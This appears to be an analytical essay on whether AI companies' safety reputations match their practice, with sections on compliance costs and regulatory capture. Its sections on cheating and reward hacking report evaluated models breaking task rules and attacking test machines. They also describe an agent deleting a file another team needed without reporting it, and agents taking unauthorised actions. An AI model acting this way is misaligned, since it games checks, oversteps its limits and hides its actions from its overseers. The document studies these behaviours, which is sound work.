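The same company can fall under different theories for different risks. Alder may work hard to prevent bad medical advice, because hospitals would notice it and leave, but do much less about weapons risks, because hospitals wouldn't notice and leave over those. Its reputation probably won't reflect that difference. A hospital buyer who has had three good years with Alder's chatbot may well conclude that Alder is careful in general, although those years are hardly any evidence about how it handles weapons risks.

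## Do AI companies' safety reputations match their practice?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives school-style grades to nine AI companies, so a buyer such as a hospital can look beyond its own experience with a company's chatbot. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six results to get each company's overall grade.

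| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Current harms | Information sharing | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D− | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | C− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | C− | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D | No |
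| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | D− | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D− | No |

The institute found that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The institute did not name Anthropic in that finding, but says it is among the companies that have retreated from promises to pause.

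### What the grades measure

The index mostly grades policies and disclosures. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, four concern published safety frameworks, and others cover topics such as whistleblowing policies and strategies for extreme risks. Only four are scores from standard tests of how models behave, and all four are in the current-harms area, which makes up a sixth of the overall score.

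One indicator gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. The five companies that answered took the top five places, with Z.ai ahead of Alibaba Cloud by a hundredth of a point. xAI had answered before but did not this time, and it fell from fourth to seventh. This doesn't prove that answering raised anyone's grade, because companies with more safety work to report may be more willing to fill in surveys. But the institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling a company that discloses little from one that does little, and that it must assume official reports are truthful. Alder would do well on this index, while Birch would do badly.

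The same three companies lead the current-harms column, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers that have published no safety framework, both outscore Meta, which has one. The two Chinese developers could be real examples of Birch. However, this column also covers military work, privacy and past incidents, so Meta's D− may reflect those as much as its models' behaviour.

The reviewers' opinions matter too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". A worried panel probably marks every company down, which would leave their ranking unchanged. But it might also favour companies whose leaders talk about catastrophe, and one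 indicator assesses whether they do.

Mistral, the French company in last place, told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own. Customers can download Mistral's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and add whatever safety controls they need. Mistral is partly right, because one indicator covers whether a developer stops customers from training away a model's safeguards, which is very hard once customers have the weights. But a company that releases its weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, so openness can't fully explain Mistral's ranking.

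### Promises to pause

The most demanding promise AI companies made was to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all made this pledge, and all four have since weakened or dropped it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require the company to put a matching safeguard in place or pause if a model reached a given level of capability. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives two explanations from inside the company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable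 judgements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The Future of Life Institute describes the other companies' reasons only in outline, but notes that some of the four now make pausing depend on what their competitors do.

Karnofsky's argument is plausible because if a company must stop work whenever it finds a danger, its staff have a reason not to find one. Dropping the pledge could therefore make their testing more honest. Kaplan's argument is harder to reconcile with the original promise, since competitors were always likely to race ahead. Hermle and Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes, predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". A promise to pause barely constrains a company until a dangerous model arrives, so the company can benefit from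 a reputation for safety for years and withdraw the promise before having to keep it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The dropped pledges alone don't support a claim that strong, because a company that withdraws a promise to stop may still stop. According to the commentary *anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning later in 2026 out of concern about what this training, which rewards a model for good results, was teaching its models. The pause covered only part of the company's work, but no remaining pledge seems to have required it.

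Anthropic's record on military work is also mixed. The company lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, which is much stronger evidence of sincerity than a published policy. Yet the panel criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded he did not know how the military had used the system in one such strike, but said the use had not crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision.

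Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed having the option of a coordinated pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. According to the Future of Life Institute, every such call requires that several companies in several countries, including China, stop together on terms each can verify. These conditions may be sensible, but they make the companies' new position nearly impossible to test, because no company has to act until all the others agree.

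### Other promises, and what companies did

In 2023 the White House also obtained eight broader voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, which agreed to make sure that their products were safe before release, to secure their systems and to earn the public's trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) examines whether companies kept these commitments, but the wording of the commitments makes that hard to judge. Those made by the first seven companies covered only models more powerful overall than any in the industry at the time. The commitments were also meant to last only until regulations on the same issues came into force, which has arguably now happened in California and the European Union.

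The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has compared more specific rules with individual releases. Gallagher describes its findings on four companies, three of which lead the index.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and rated it "High" for cybersecurity capability, its first model to get that rating. The Midas Project argues that under OpenAI's own framework, the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators,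 Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the framework.

Google promises in its framework to run new risk evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance", but it may have skipped them for Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. Google updated Deep Think on 12 February 2026, and the new version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson said that the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later said that Google had done further safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on it from the start. If so, the public had access to a new frontier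 model for seven days without a published evaluation of it.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, had set itself a numerical limit. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. The company said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on a user's behalf, as coding agents do.

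Just before SB 53 took effect in California, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework defines levels of risk but, according to Gallagher, does not commit the company to any particular safeguard at each level. The more detailed promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, and a compliance audit would probably check only the vaguer, legally binding framework.

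An innocent explanation for this arrangement is that a company that risked a penalty for missing ambitious targets would have good reason to stop setting them, and keeping two documents lets it continue. But this explanation is less convincing because Anthropic dropped the pause from its voluntary policy the following February.

The four cases differ in strength. The Google case depends on an inference about which model was running, and the OpenAI case depends on how one reads a policy. xAI's breach is the easiest to see because xAI wrote down a number. DeepSeek and Mistral have no full safety framework to break, so counting broken promises would rank them above OpenAI and Anthropic. That would hardly show that their models were safer.

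### How often the models cheat

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how often models broke the rules during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a model as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke a rule to reach the goal. For example, some models searched the internet for the solution, and others attacked the computer running the test.

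A second AI model read the record of each run and flagged the cheating. AISI compared its verdicts with examples that people had found by hand, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor probably missed some cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs of each model:

- GPT-5.4 (OpenAI): 14.1 percent
- GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI): 12.6 percent
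- GPT-5.5 (OpenAI): 11.4 percent
- Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic): 9.1 percent
- Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic): 7.8 percent

Neighbours on this list are too close to rank. Opus 4.7 cheated in about 43 runs and GPT-5.5 in 54. When two rates, p₁ and p₂, each come from *n* runs, the standard error of the difference between them is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

The measured difference between these two models' cheating rates is 2.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.0 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1.5 to +6.2 points, which includes zero. If the two models were equally prone to cheating, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. If the measured rates were exactly right, AISI would need roughly 2,700 runs of each model to have a good chance of confirming the difference.

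The gap between the top and bottom of the list, 14.1 and 7.8 percent, is unlikely to be due to chance, and so is the gap between the companies' combined rates, 12.7 percent for OpenAI and 8.4 percent for Anthropic. Even these comparisons are somewhat less certain than the formula implies, because repeated runs of the same task are not fully independent. AISI also could not see all of the reasoning that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 produced, so its monitor may have missed more cheating by those models than by Anthropic's.

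AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated. It thinks the details of training matter a good deal, which makes the cheating rate at least partly a measure of safety practice.

The cheating rate also depends heavily on what the tester tells the model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a security company's test of 22 models on 23 tasks, under three sets of instructions. With no warning, models cheated 33.0 percent of the time. A warning that listed the banned behaviours and threatened automatic failure cut this to 8.5 percent. That drop is about four times the gap between AISI's best and worst models, although four models cheated more when warned. Cheating rates from different tests therefore can't be compared, and a developer that chose its own instructions could make its models look much better.

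### Gray Swan's results

On 1 December 2026, a security company launched Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which offers a wider comparison. One of its 17 benchmarks covers *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent takes a shortcut that satisfies a task's scoring without doing the task as intended. The test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

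Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven of the 20 places. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 percent. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent of runs and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The margins of error are wide enough to leave some doubt about the order of the leaders, but not about whether they cheated less than Grok 4.7. For Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

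The tracker also measures safeguards by the chance that a single attempt to trick a model into helping with chemical or biological weapons will succeed.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI does better here too, but that doesn't necessarily make it safe, because an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 of them would have about a 51 percent chance of getting past Astra's chemical safeguards at least once, and about a 95 percent chance of getting past Neon's. Real attempts are not independent, since a trick that fails once may keep failing, but Faisal reports that Gray Swan found the safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

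Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* advertises it as "trusted by the world's leading AI labs", and in October it and some of those labs jointly offered a prize pool for finding weaknesses in models, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* describes one of Gray Swan's founders, Zico Kolter, as a member of the board of OpenAI, the company Gray Swan ranked first.

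That is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that anyone adjusted the scores. Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on 12 more benchmarks, yet InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists Nvidia's models among the worst for reward hacking, along with those of Z.ai and Moonshot. Gray Swan publishes its results for each model and environment, so outsiders can check its arithmetic, but they can't repeat its tests because it keeps the test items private to prevent developers from training on them.

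### Whether the rankings agree

The next table sets the index beside the two cheating tests, for the five companies with a grade and at least one test result.

| Company | Safety index | AISI cheating rate, July | Gray Swan reward hacking, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 7.8% to 9.1% | 4.1% (Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5); 14.1% (Opus 5) |
| OpenAI | C | 11.4% to 14.1% | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra); 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
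| Google DeepMind | C | Not included | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Z.ai | D− | Not included | Between 16.6% and 44.1%, the range for open-weight models |
| xAI | F | Not included | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

If each company is represented by its best model, Gray Swan's order matches the index's, except that OpenAI and Anthropic trade places. A random order of five companies would come at least that close only about 4 percent of the time. This is a little surprising, because the index relies so much on documents. It suggests that companies that publish more about safety also tend, very roughly, to train better-behaved models. But the comparison covers only five companies and one kind of misbehaviour.

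Anthropic's models cheated less than OpenAI's in AISI's test, and OpenAI's cheated less in Gray Swan's, but the tasks differed and OpenAI had released a new generation of models in between. The ranking also changes with the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

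Cheating rates can differ far more among one company's models than among the leading companies' best models. Google's highest and lowest rates are 55 percentage points apart, while the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are within about 7 points of one another. Anthropic's Opus 5, at 14.1 percent, cheated more than Google's Gemini 4 Neon, so a buyer who chose by company could easily end up with the worse model. Some of the variation reflects progress, since Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash predates the Gemini 4 models. But companies still sell older and cheaper models alongside their best ones, so a certificate for Google as a company would cover both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

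It matters for the first premise whether a firm's reputation for safety exceeds its own practice or exceeds what it deserves compared with its rivals. Suppose customers rate Alder's caution 9 out of 10 when it deserves 6. If its rivals deserve 3, customers who choose Alder for its reputation still get the safest supplier. But if its rival Birch deserves 6 or 7, Alder gets business through its reputation that it hasn't earned.

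The companies' record on promises is evidence of the first kind of gap. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all weakened pledges that helped make them look careful, and the Midas Project has seriously questioned whether each is committed to its published rules. Their models are not completely safe either. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation.

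The entrenchment argument depends on the second kind of gap, for which there is much less evidence. xAI also broke its own rule, and its model did far worse on reward hacking than the leaders' models. The closest example of a better-behaved rival with a weaker reputation comes from the index's current-harms grades, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud beat Meta, but Meta's overall grade was only a D+.

The gap could still be large for dangers that outsiders have not measured. One is the theft of a model's weights, which would let a criminal or a foreign government run the model without its maker's safeguards. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on preventing such theft, and the Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess this spending. A company with an excellent reputation could be the most vulnerable to theft without its customers or the people who grade it knowing.

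## Do compliance costs keep smaller AI firms out?

A safety rule could protect Alder even if nobody overrated its safety, by costing its rivals more than they can afford. Suppose a law costs every developer 2 million a year in staff, documents and audits. That is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company that earns 500 million a year and 40 percent for one that earns 5 million. The expense would barely affect the large company but might force the small one to close.

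Whether this happens in AI depends on how much the real laws cost and whether small companies have to pay.

### What the estimates say

The most detailed estimate for general-purpose models is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. It covers the cost of complying with a draft article from the European Parliament, the strictest version then under negotiation. For internal testing, it assumed five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months per model. It based the cost of outside evaluation on expert interviews and on costs in other regulated industries, and took the cost of documentation and quality management from an earlier European Commission assessment.

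| Training compute (operations) | Internal testing | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality system | Total | Investment in the model | Compliance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | €1.99 billion | 0.07% |

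The largest model costs about 33 times as much to build as the smallest, but only 1.7 times as much to bring into compliance. Compliance therefore adds proportionally more to smaller developers' costs, consistent with the fixed-cost argument. But an additional €824,000 in compliance costs is unlikely to deter a company that has raised €61 million for a model.

These figures could easily be too low. The Future Society assumed that every company already had a team attacking its own models and counted only the extra work, so a newcomer without such a team would pay more. It also used the estimate to argue for stricter rules. The final Act differs from the draft, and the EU's code of practice gives no figure. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the code says only that assessing and reducing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

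American estimates are rougher. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. It estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Three industry groups objected that this was far too low. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports first-year estimates for the same rule from three chatbots that Rinehart asked to act as compliance officers. They were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours.

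Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, then used a similar method on New York's RAISE Act. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he reports estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 for each later year. These are a chatbot's guesses, which are weak evidence, and the bill still contained a third-party audit that the final law lacks. But at $395 an hour, the rate Rinehart found for contract engineers, even the highest estimate comes to about $1.1 million, or about 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's main duties. For SB 53, the California Legislature's fiscal analysis covers costs to the state, not to developers.

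The larger cost estimates in the European debate mostly concern a different part of the AI Act, the rules for "high-risk" uses such as software that assesses students. These rules can apply to a small company that has never trained a general-purpose model. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, put the compliance cost for a small business with one such product at up to €400,000. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, objected that this estimate misused CEPS's own research for the Commission. CEPS had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 for a new quality management system and €71,400 a year to maintain it, and said that only a company with no such system would pay the full amount.

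Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's study, defended including the quality system because it costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already had one, so counting it would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Both sides could be right about different companies, since an established medical device maker probably has a quality system but a start-up with eight employees probably doesn't.

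Germany's Federal Statistical Office later estimated that compliance for a high-risk system would cost roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year. That is close to the upper figure in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a Parliament Magazine opinion piece against the Act's burden. For a company with €5 million in annual revenue, a €400,000 bill would take 8 percent of it. That could keep some small companies out of the market for hiring or medical software, but it wouldn't do much to protect frontier developers from each other.

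In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter paperwork for more small and mid-sized companies. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that a mid-sized company would save about €2,000 in documentation costs per high-risk system, and reports that no reliable cost evidence exists for several of the other changes. A saving that small is unlikely to determine which companies survive.

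### Exemptions and the price of a frontier model

The company with 5 million in revenue would be exempt from the main duties of the American state laws, which begin at $500 million. At that level, a fixed cost of 2 million is 0.4 percent of revenue, as in the example. New York's law also exempts companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A small company that trains a frontier model still has some duties. For example, New York requires it to publish a report on the model, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that California's incident-reporting deadlines apply to every frontier developer.

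The European rules for the largest models apply regardless of a company's revenue, but the Act offers small companies some help. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) lists training, standard templates, direct contact with regulators and priority access to "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under official supervision. Small companies would get advice sooner, but they would still have to do the compliance work.

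These compliance costs are small compared with the cost of training the model. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier draft of the California bill, reports expert estimates in the high tens of millions of dollars for one training run at the 10²⁶ threshold. The Future Society's figure of almost €2 billion is higher because it includes buying chips and other hardware and paying staff for a year. Compliance at €1.4 million would be about 2 percent of the cost of an $80 million run. If the true compliance cost were ten times higher, it would be about a fifth of that run's cost, but still less than 1 percent of the €2 billion.

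So a start-up that rented computers for a single large training run might find compliance expensive, especially in Europe. But to compete with the leaders, it would also have to serve millions of customers. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that this takes tens of billions of dollars in chips and billions more each year to run them. A compliance cost of $2 million a year is 0.02 percent of $10 billion. Computing costs explain why so few companies compete at the frontier, and those costs would remain even if every safety law were abolished.

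### How exempt companies could still pay

A company that no safety law covers may still face safety requirements from customers that are covered, or that are simply nervous. If Alder's hospital chain sends every supplier the same 200-question safety form, a start-up has to fill it in even if no law applies to it. *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?* (2025) offers a little direct evidence of this. It reports interviews with 11 people who work with AI, who were asked about the EU AI Act. Ten had seen no effect on their companies, and the other, a co-founder, said the company had to keep the Act in mind when it built AI for clients. The interviews took place before most of the Act applied and were mainly about the environment, so they show that customers can pass requirements down but not how often they do.

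Small suppliers often lack lawyers who can tell them which demands are reasonable. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) describes a growing set of automated tools that are meant to do this cheaply. If they work, they will reduce the advantage of having a large legal department. New York also limits one way of passing costs down. According to Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*, written before the 2026 amendment, the law voids contracts that shift a developer's liability for compliance to someone else. That rule would not stop a hospital from sending out its form.

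Fixed compute thresholds could also cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If a training run at 10²⁶ operations costs $80 million now and the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $10 million in six years. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold, so a company could cross it by improving a model it already had. The revenue threshold would still exempt small companies from the main duties in the American states, but not in Europe.

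The European Commission can change the EU threshold, according to a guide from ITM (2025), and California's Department of Technology must advise legislators each year on whether to update the state's definitions, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes measuring a model's autonomy and reach relative to the industry's most advanced systems, so that the heaviest duties stay with the leaders as technology improves. But a moving threshold weakens safety, because a model that falls below it is still as dangerous as it was before.

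Legislators can also extend a law to smaller companies on purpose. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered some models made by *distillation*, which means training one model to imitate another. Willkie (2025) reported that the minimum computing cost for these models was $5 million, a twentieth of the minimum for other frontier models. The lower minimum had a safety reason, since a cheap copy of a dangerous model may be dangerous too.

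The last route concerns companies that let customers download their models. A developer can switch off a model or watch for misuse when the model runs on its own computers, but it can do neither once thousands of people have copies, however much it spends. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, but SB 53 dropped that requirement, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model. The company could then stop offering downloads, but it couldn't recall the copies people already have.

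Unlike a fixed cost of 2 million, such duties can shut out a whole way of doing business. They would hurt small developers that attract users by giving models away, but also a company as large as Meta. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* cites Meta's decision to keep an advanced model out of the EU. Meta, which could certainly have afforded the paperwork, blamed regulatory uncertainty.

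### What happened under European privacy law

The best measurements of how buyers treat small suppliers under a new technology law come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that became enforceable on 25 May 2018. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue for violating it. Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. Many of these vendors collect personal data, so using them became a legal risk for the website.

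Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 popular websites around the GDPR's enforcement deadline. Between 23 May and early December 2018, their software opened each home page 14 times, as if from France, and recorded which vendors the page contacted. One week after the deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen from 14.5 to 12.4, or about 15 percent. Roughly three quarters of that fall came within days of the deadline, so the law is by far the most likely cause.

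The cuts hurt small vendors most. To measure concentration, Johnson and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all vendors:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The concentration index, calculated with market shares in percent, is 10,000 for a monopoly and 100 for a market of 100 equal vendors. It rose 17 percent, from 146 to 171. In advertising, the category regulators had criticised most, it rose 25 percent. When a site that had used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time.

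Google's share of all links between websites and vendors rose from 28.8 to 31.9 percent, and Facebook's from 3.4 to 3.6 percent. Among the remaining vendors, concentration fell slightly. The overall market shrank, however, and both companies lost business even as their shares of it grew. For example, the proportion of sites using Facebook fell from 49.8 to 45.0 percent.

By December, vendor use and overall concentration were back to about where they had started, although advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated. They may have recovered because regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. A new industry consent standard in autumn 2020 and a French enforcement deadline in spring 2021 both coincided with fewer vendors and higher concentration, so the effect may return whenever websites expect enforcement. Many vendors did not regain the customers they had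 lost. Only a third of the broken links between websites and vendors had been restored by December, and most of the growth came from websites trying vendors they had not used before.

The later figures are less certain than the first week's. Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected websites for comparison and only one scan from before the deadline, so they couldn't separate the law's lasting effect from the industry's usual growth. They also counted links, not prices or revenue. But Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose (*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*).

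The GDPR study is better evidence that customers pass requirements down than that fixed costs keep small firms out. The small vendors lost business because websites dropped them, and very few had left the market. AI customers have less reason to drop small suppliers, because the frontier AI laws fine the developer, while under the GDPR a website could be fined for its own part in sharing data. A website could also drop one of its 14 vendors easily, but a hospital with a single AI supplier would have to find a replacement. That difficulty helps small AI companies keep the customers they have, but makes it harder for others to win their first. If nervous buyers all chose a large supplier in the first year of a new law, they would probably be slower to try others than the websites were.

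### Large companies and trusted companies

Google and Facebook gained even though regulators in Europe and America were already scrutinising their privacy practices. They were also harder for websites to use lawfully, because in 2018 neither took part in the industry's standard system for passing on visitors' consent. Websites kept them anyway. Johnson and colleagues suggest that large vendors may have had better products, or offered better compliance and drawn regulators' attention away from the websites. In either case, a company could benefit from a privacy rule without being the one people trusted most with their data.

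Fixed costs depend even less on reputation. Suppose Alder has an equally large rival, Cedar, with no particular reputation for care. Each earns 500 million and pays 2 million to comply. The expense may protect both from a company that earns 5 million. Fewer newcomers might mean higher prices and less innovation, which would be a good reason to worry about the rule, but Cedar would benefit as much as Alder.

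Alder would gain on Cedar only if Alder's reputation, or the staff behind it, made compliance cheaper. That is plausible, since Alder already employs people who write risk reports. It might pay 0.5 million in the first year while Cedar paid the full 2 million. But the difference is only 0.3 percent of Cedar's revenue, and much of it should disappear once Cedar has hired its own staff and written its first framework. In the chatbots' estimates for the RAISE Act, costs are also much lower after the first year.

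The delay might hurt Cedar more than the expense. If Cedar lost a long hospital contract while preparing for its audit, as Birch did, it could lose far more than 1.5 million. A cheaper audit would not prevent such a loss unless it also came sooner.

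## Have AI companies shaped safety rules to suit themselves?

A company could make sure it passes early by helping to write the rules. If Alder persuades legislators to require exactly the reports it already publishes, it complies on the first day, while Birch and Cedar are still hiring the staff they need to comply. AI companies have tried to influence safety laws. To accuse them of regulatory capture is to claim, in addition, that the resulting laws serve the companies at the public's expense.

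### The accusation

The free-market version comes from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that applies Yandle's theory to AI. Safety campaigners are the Baptists, and the large AI developers are the bootleggers, motivated by competition. Prices for generative AI, adjusted for quality, have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023, and the technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind. A developer that can't stay ahead by building better products might try to do it through regulation. It would have a good opportunity, since legislators depend on the industry for technical knowledge, and start-ups that don't exist yet can't lobby against a bad rule that would keep them out. R Street accepts that many campaigners are sincere, but thinks the resulting laws are the same either way.

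Some people who want more regulation are suspicious too. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called President Trump a fool for saying AI needs no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described online how he had helped draft AI bills. One critic, Alexey Fateev, asked why the head of a private company was designing American law, and accused him of seeking control over who may develop AI. Others thought he wanted to suppress the open models that threaten Anthropic's business, according to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report.

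Showing regulatory capture requires evidence of both a bad result and a company's role in causing it. R Street argues that the large developers have a motive and an opportunity, but it doesn't identify a law that they obtained and that left the public worse off. The falling prices it cites also suggest that no company has entrenched itself so far.

### What policy experts feared in 2024

That two-part definition comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, the most systematic study of the question. They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation in the United States and Europe. Nobody they contacted worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The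 interviewer showed each expert a table of ways in which companies can influence policy, and asked which mattered most in AI. The experts most often chose these:

- Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider (15 interviews)
- Advocacy, such as lobbying, private meetings and dinners (13)
- Influence over academics, for example by funding their laboratories (10)
- Information management, or withholding some facts and publicising others (9)
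- Status, meaning officials' deference to prominent executives and engineers (7)
- Influence over the media (7)

One expert worried that companies were setting the agenda for regulation with voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The prediction was a good one, since SB 53 later required every large developer to publish a policy of roughly that kind. But Wei and colleagues point out that agenda-setting isn't always harmful, because a company may propose a good rule.

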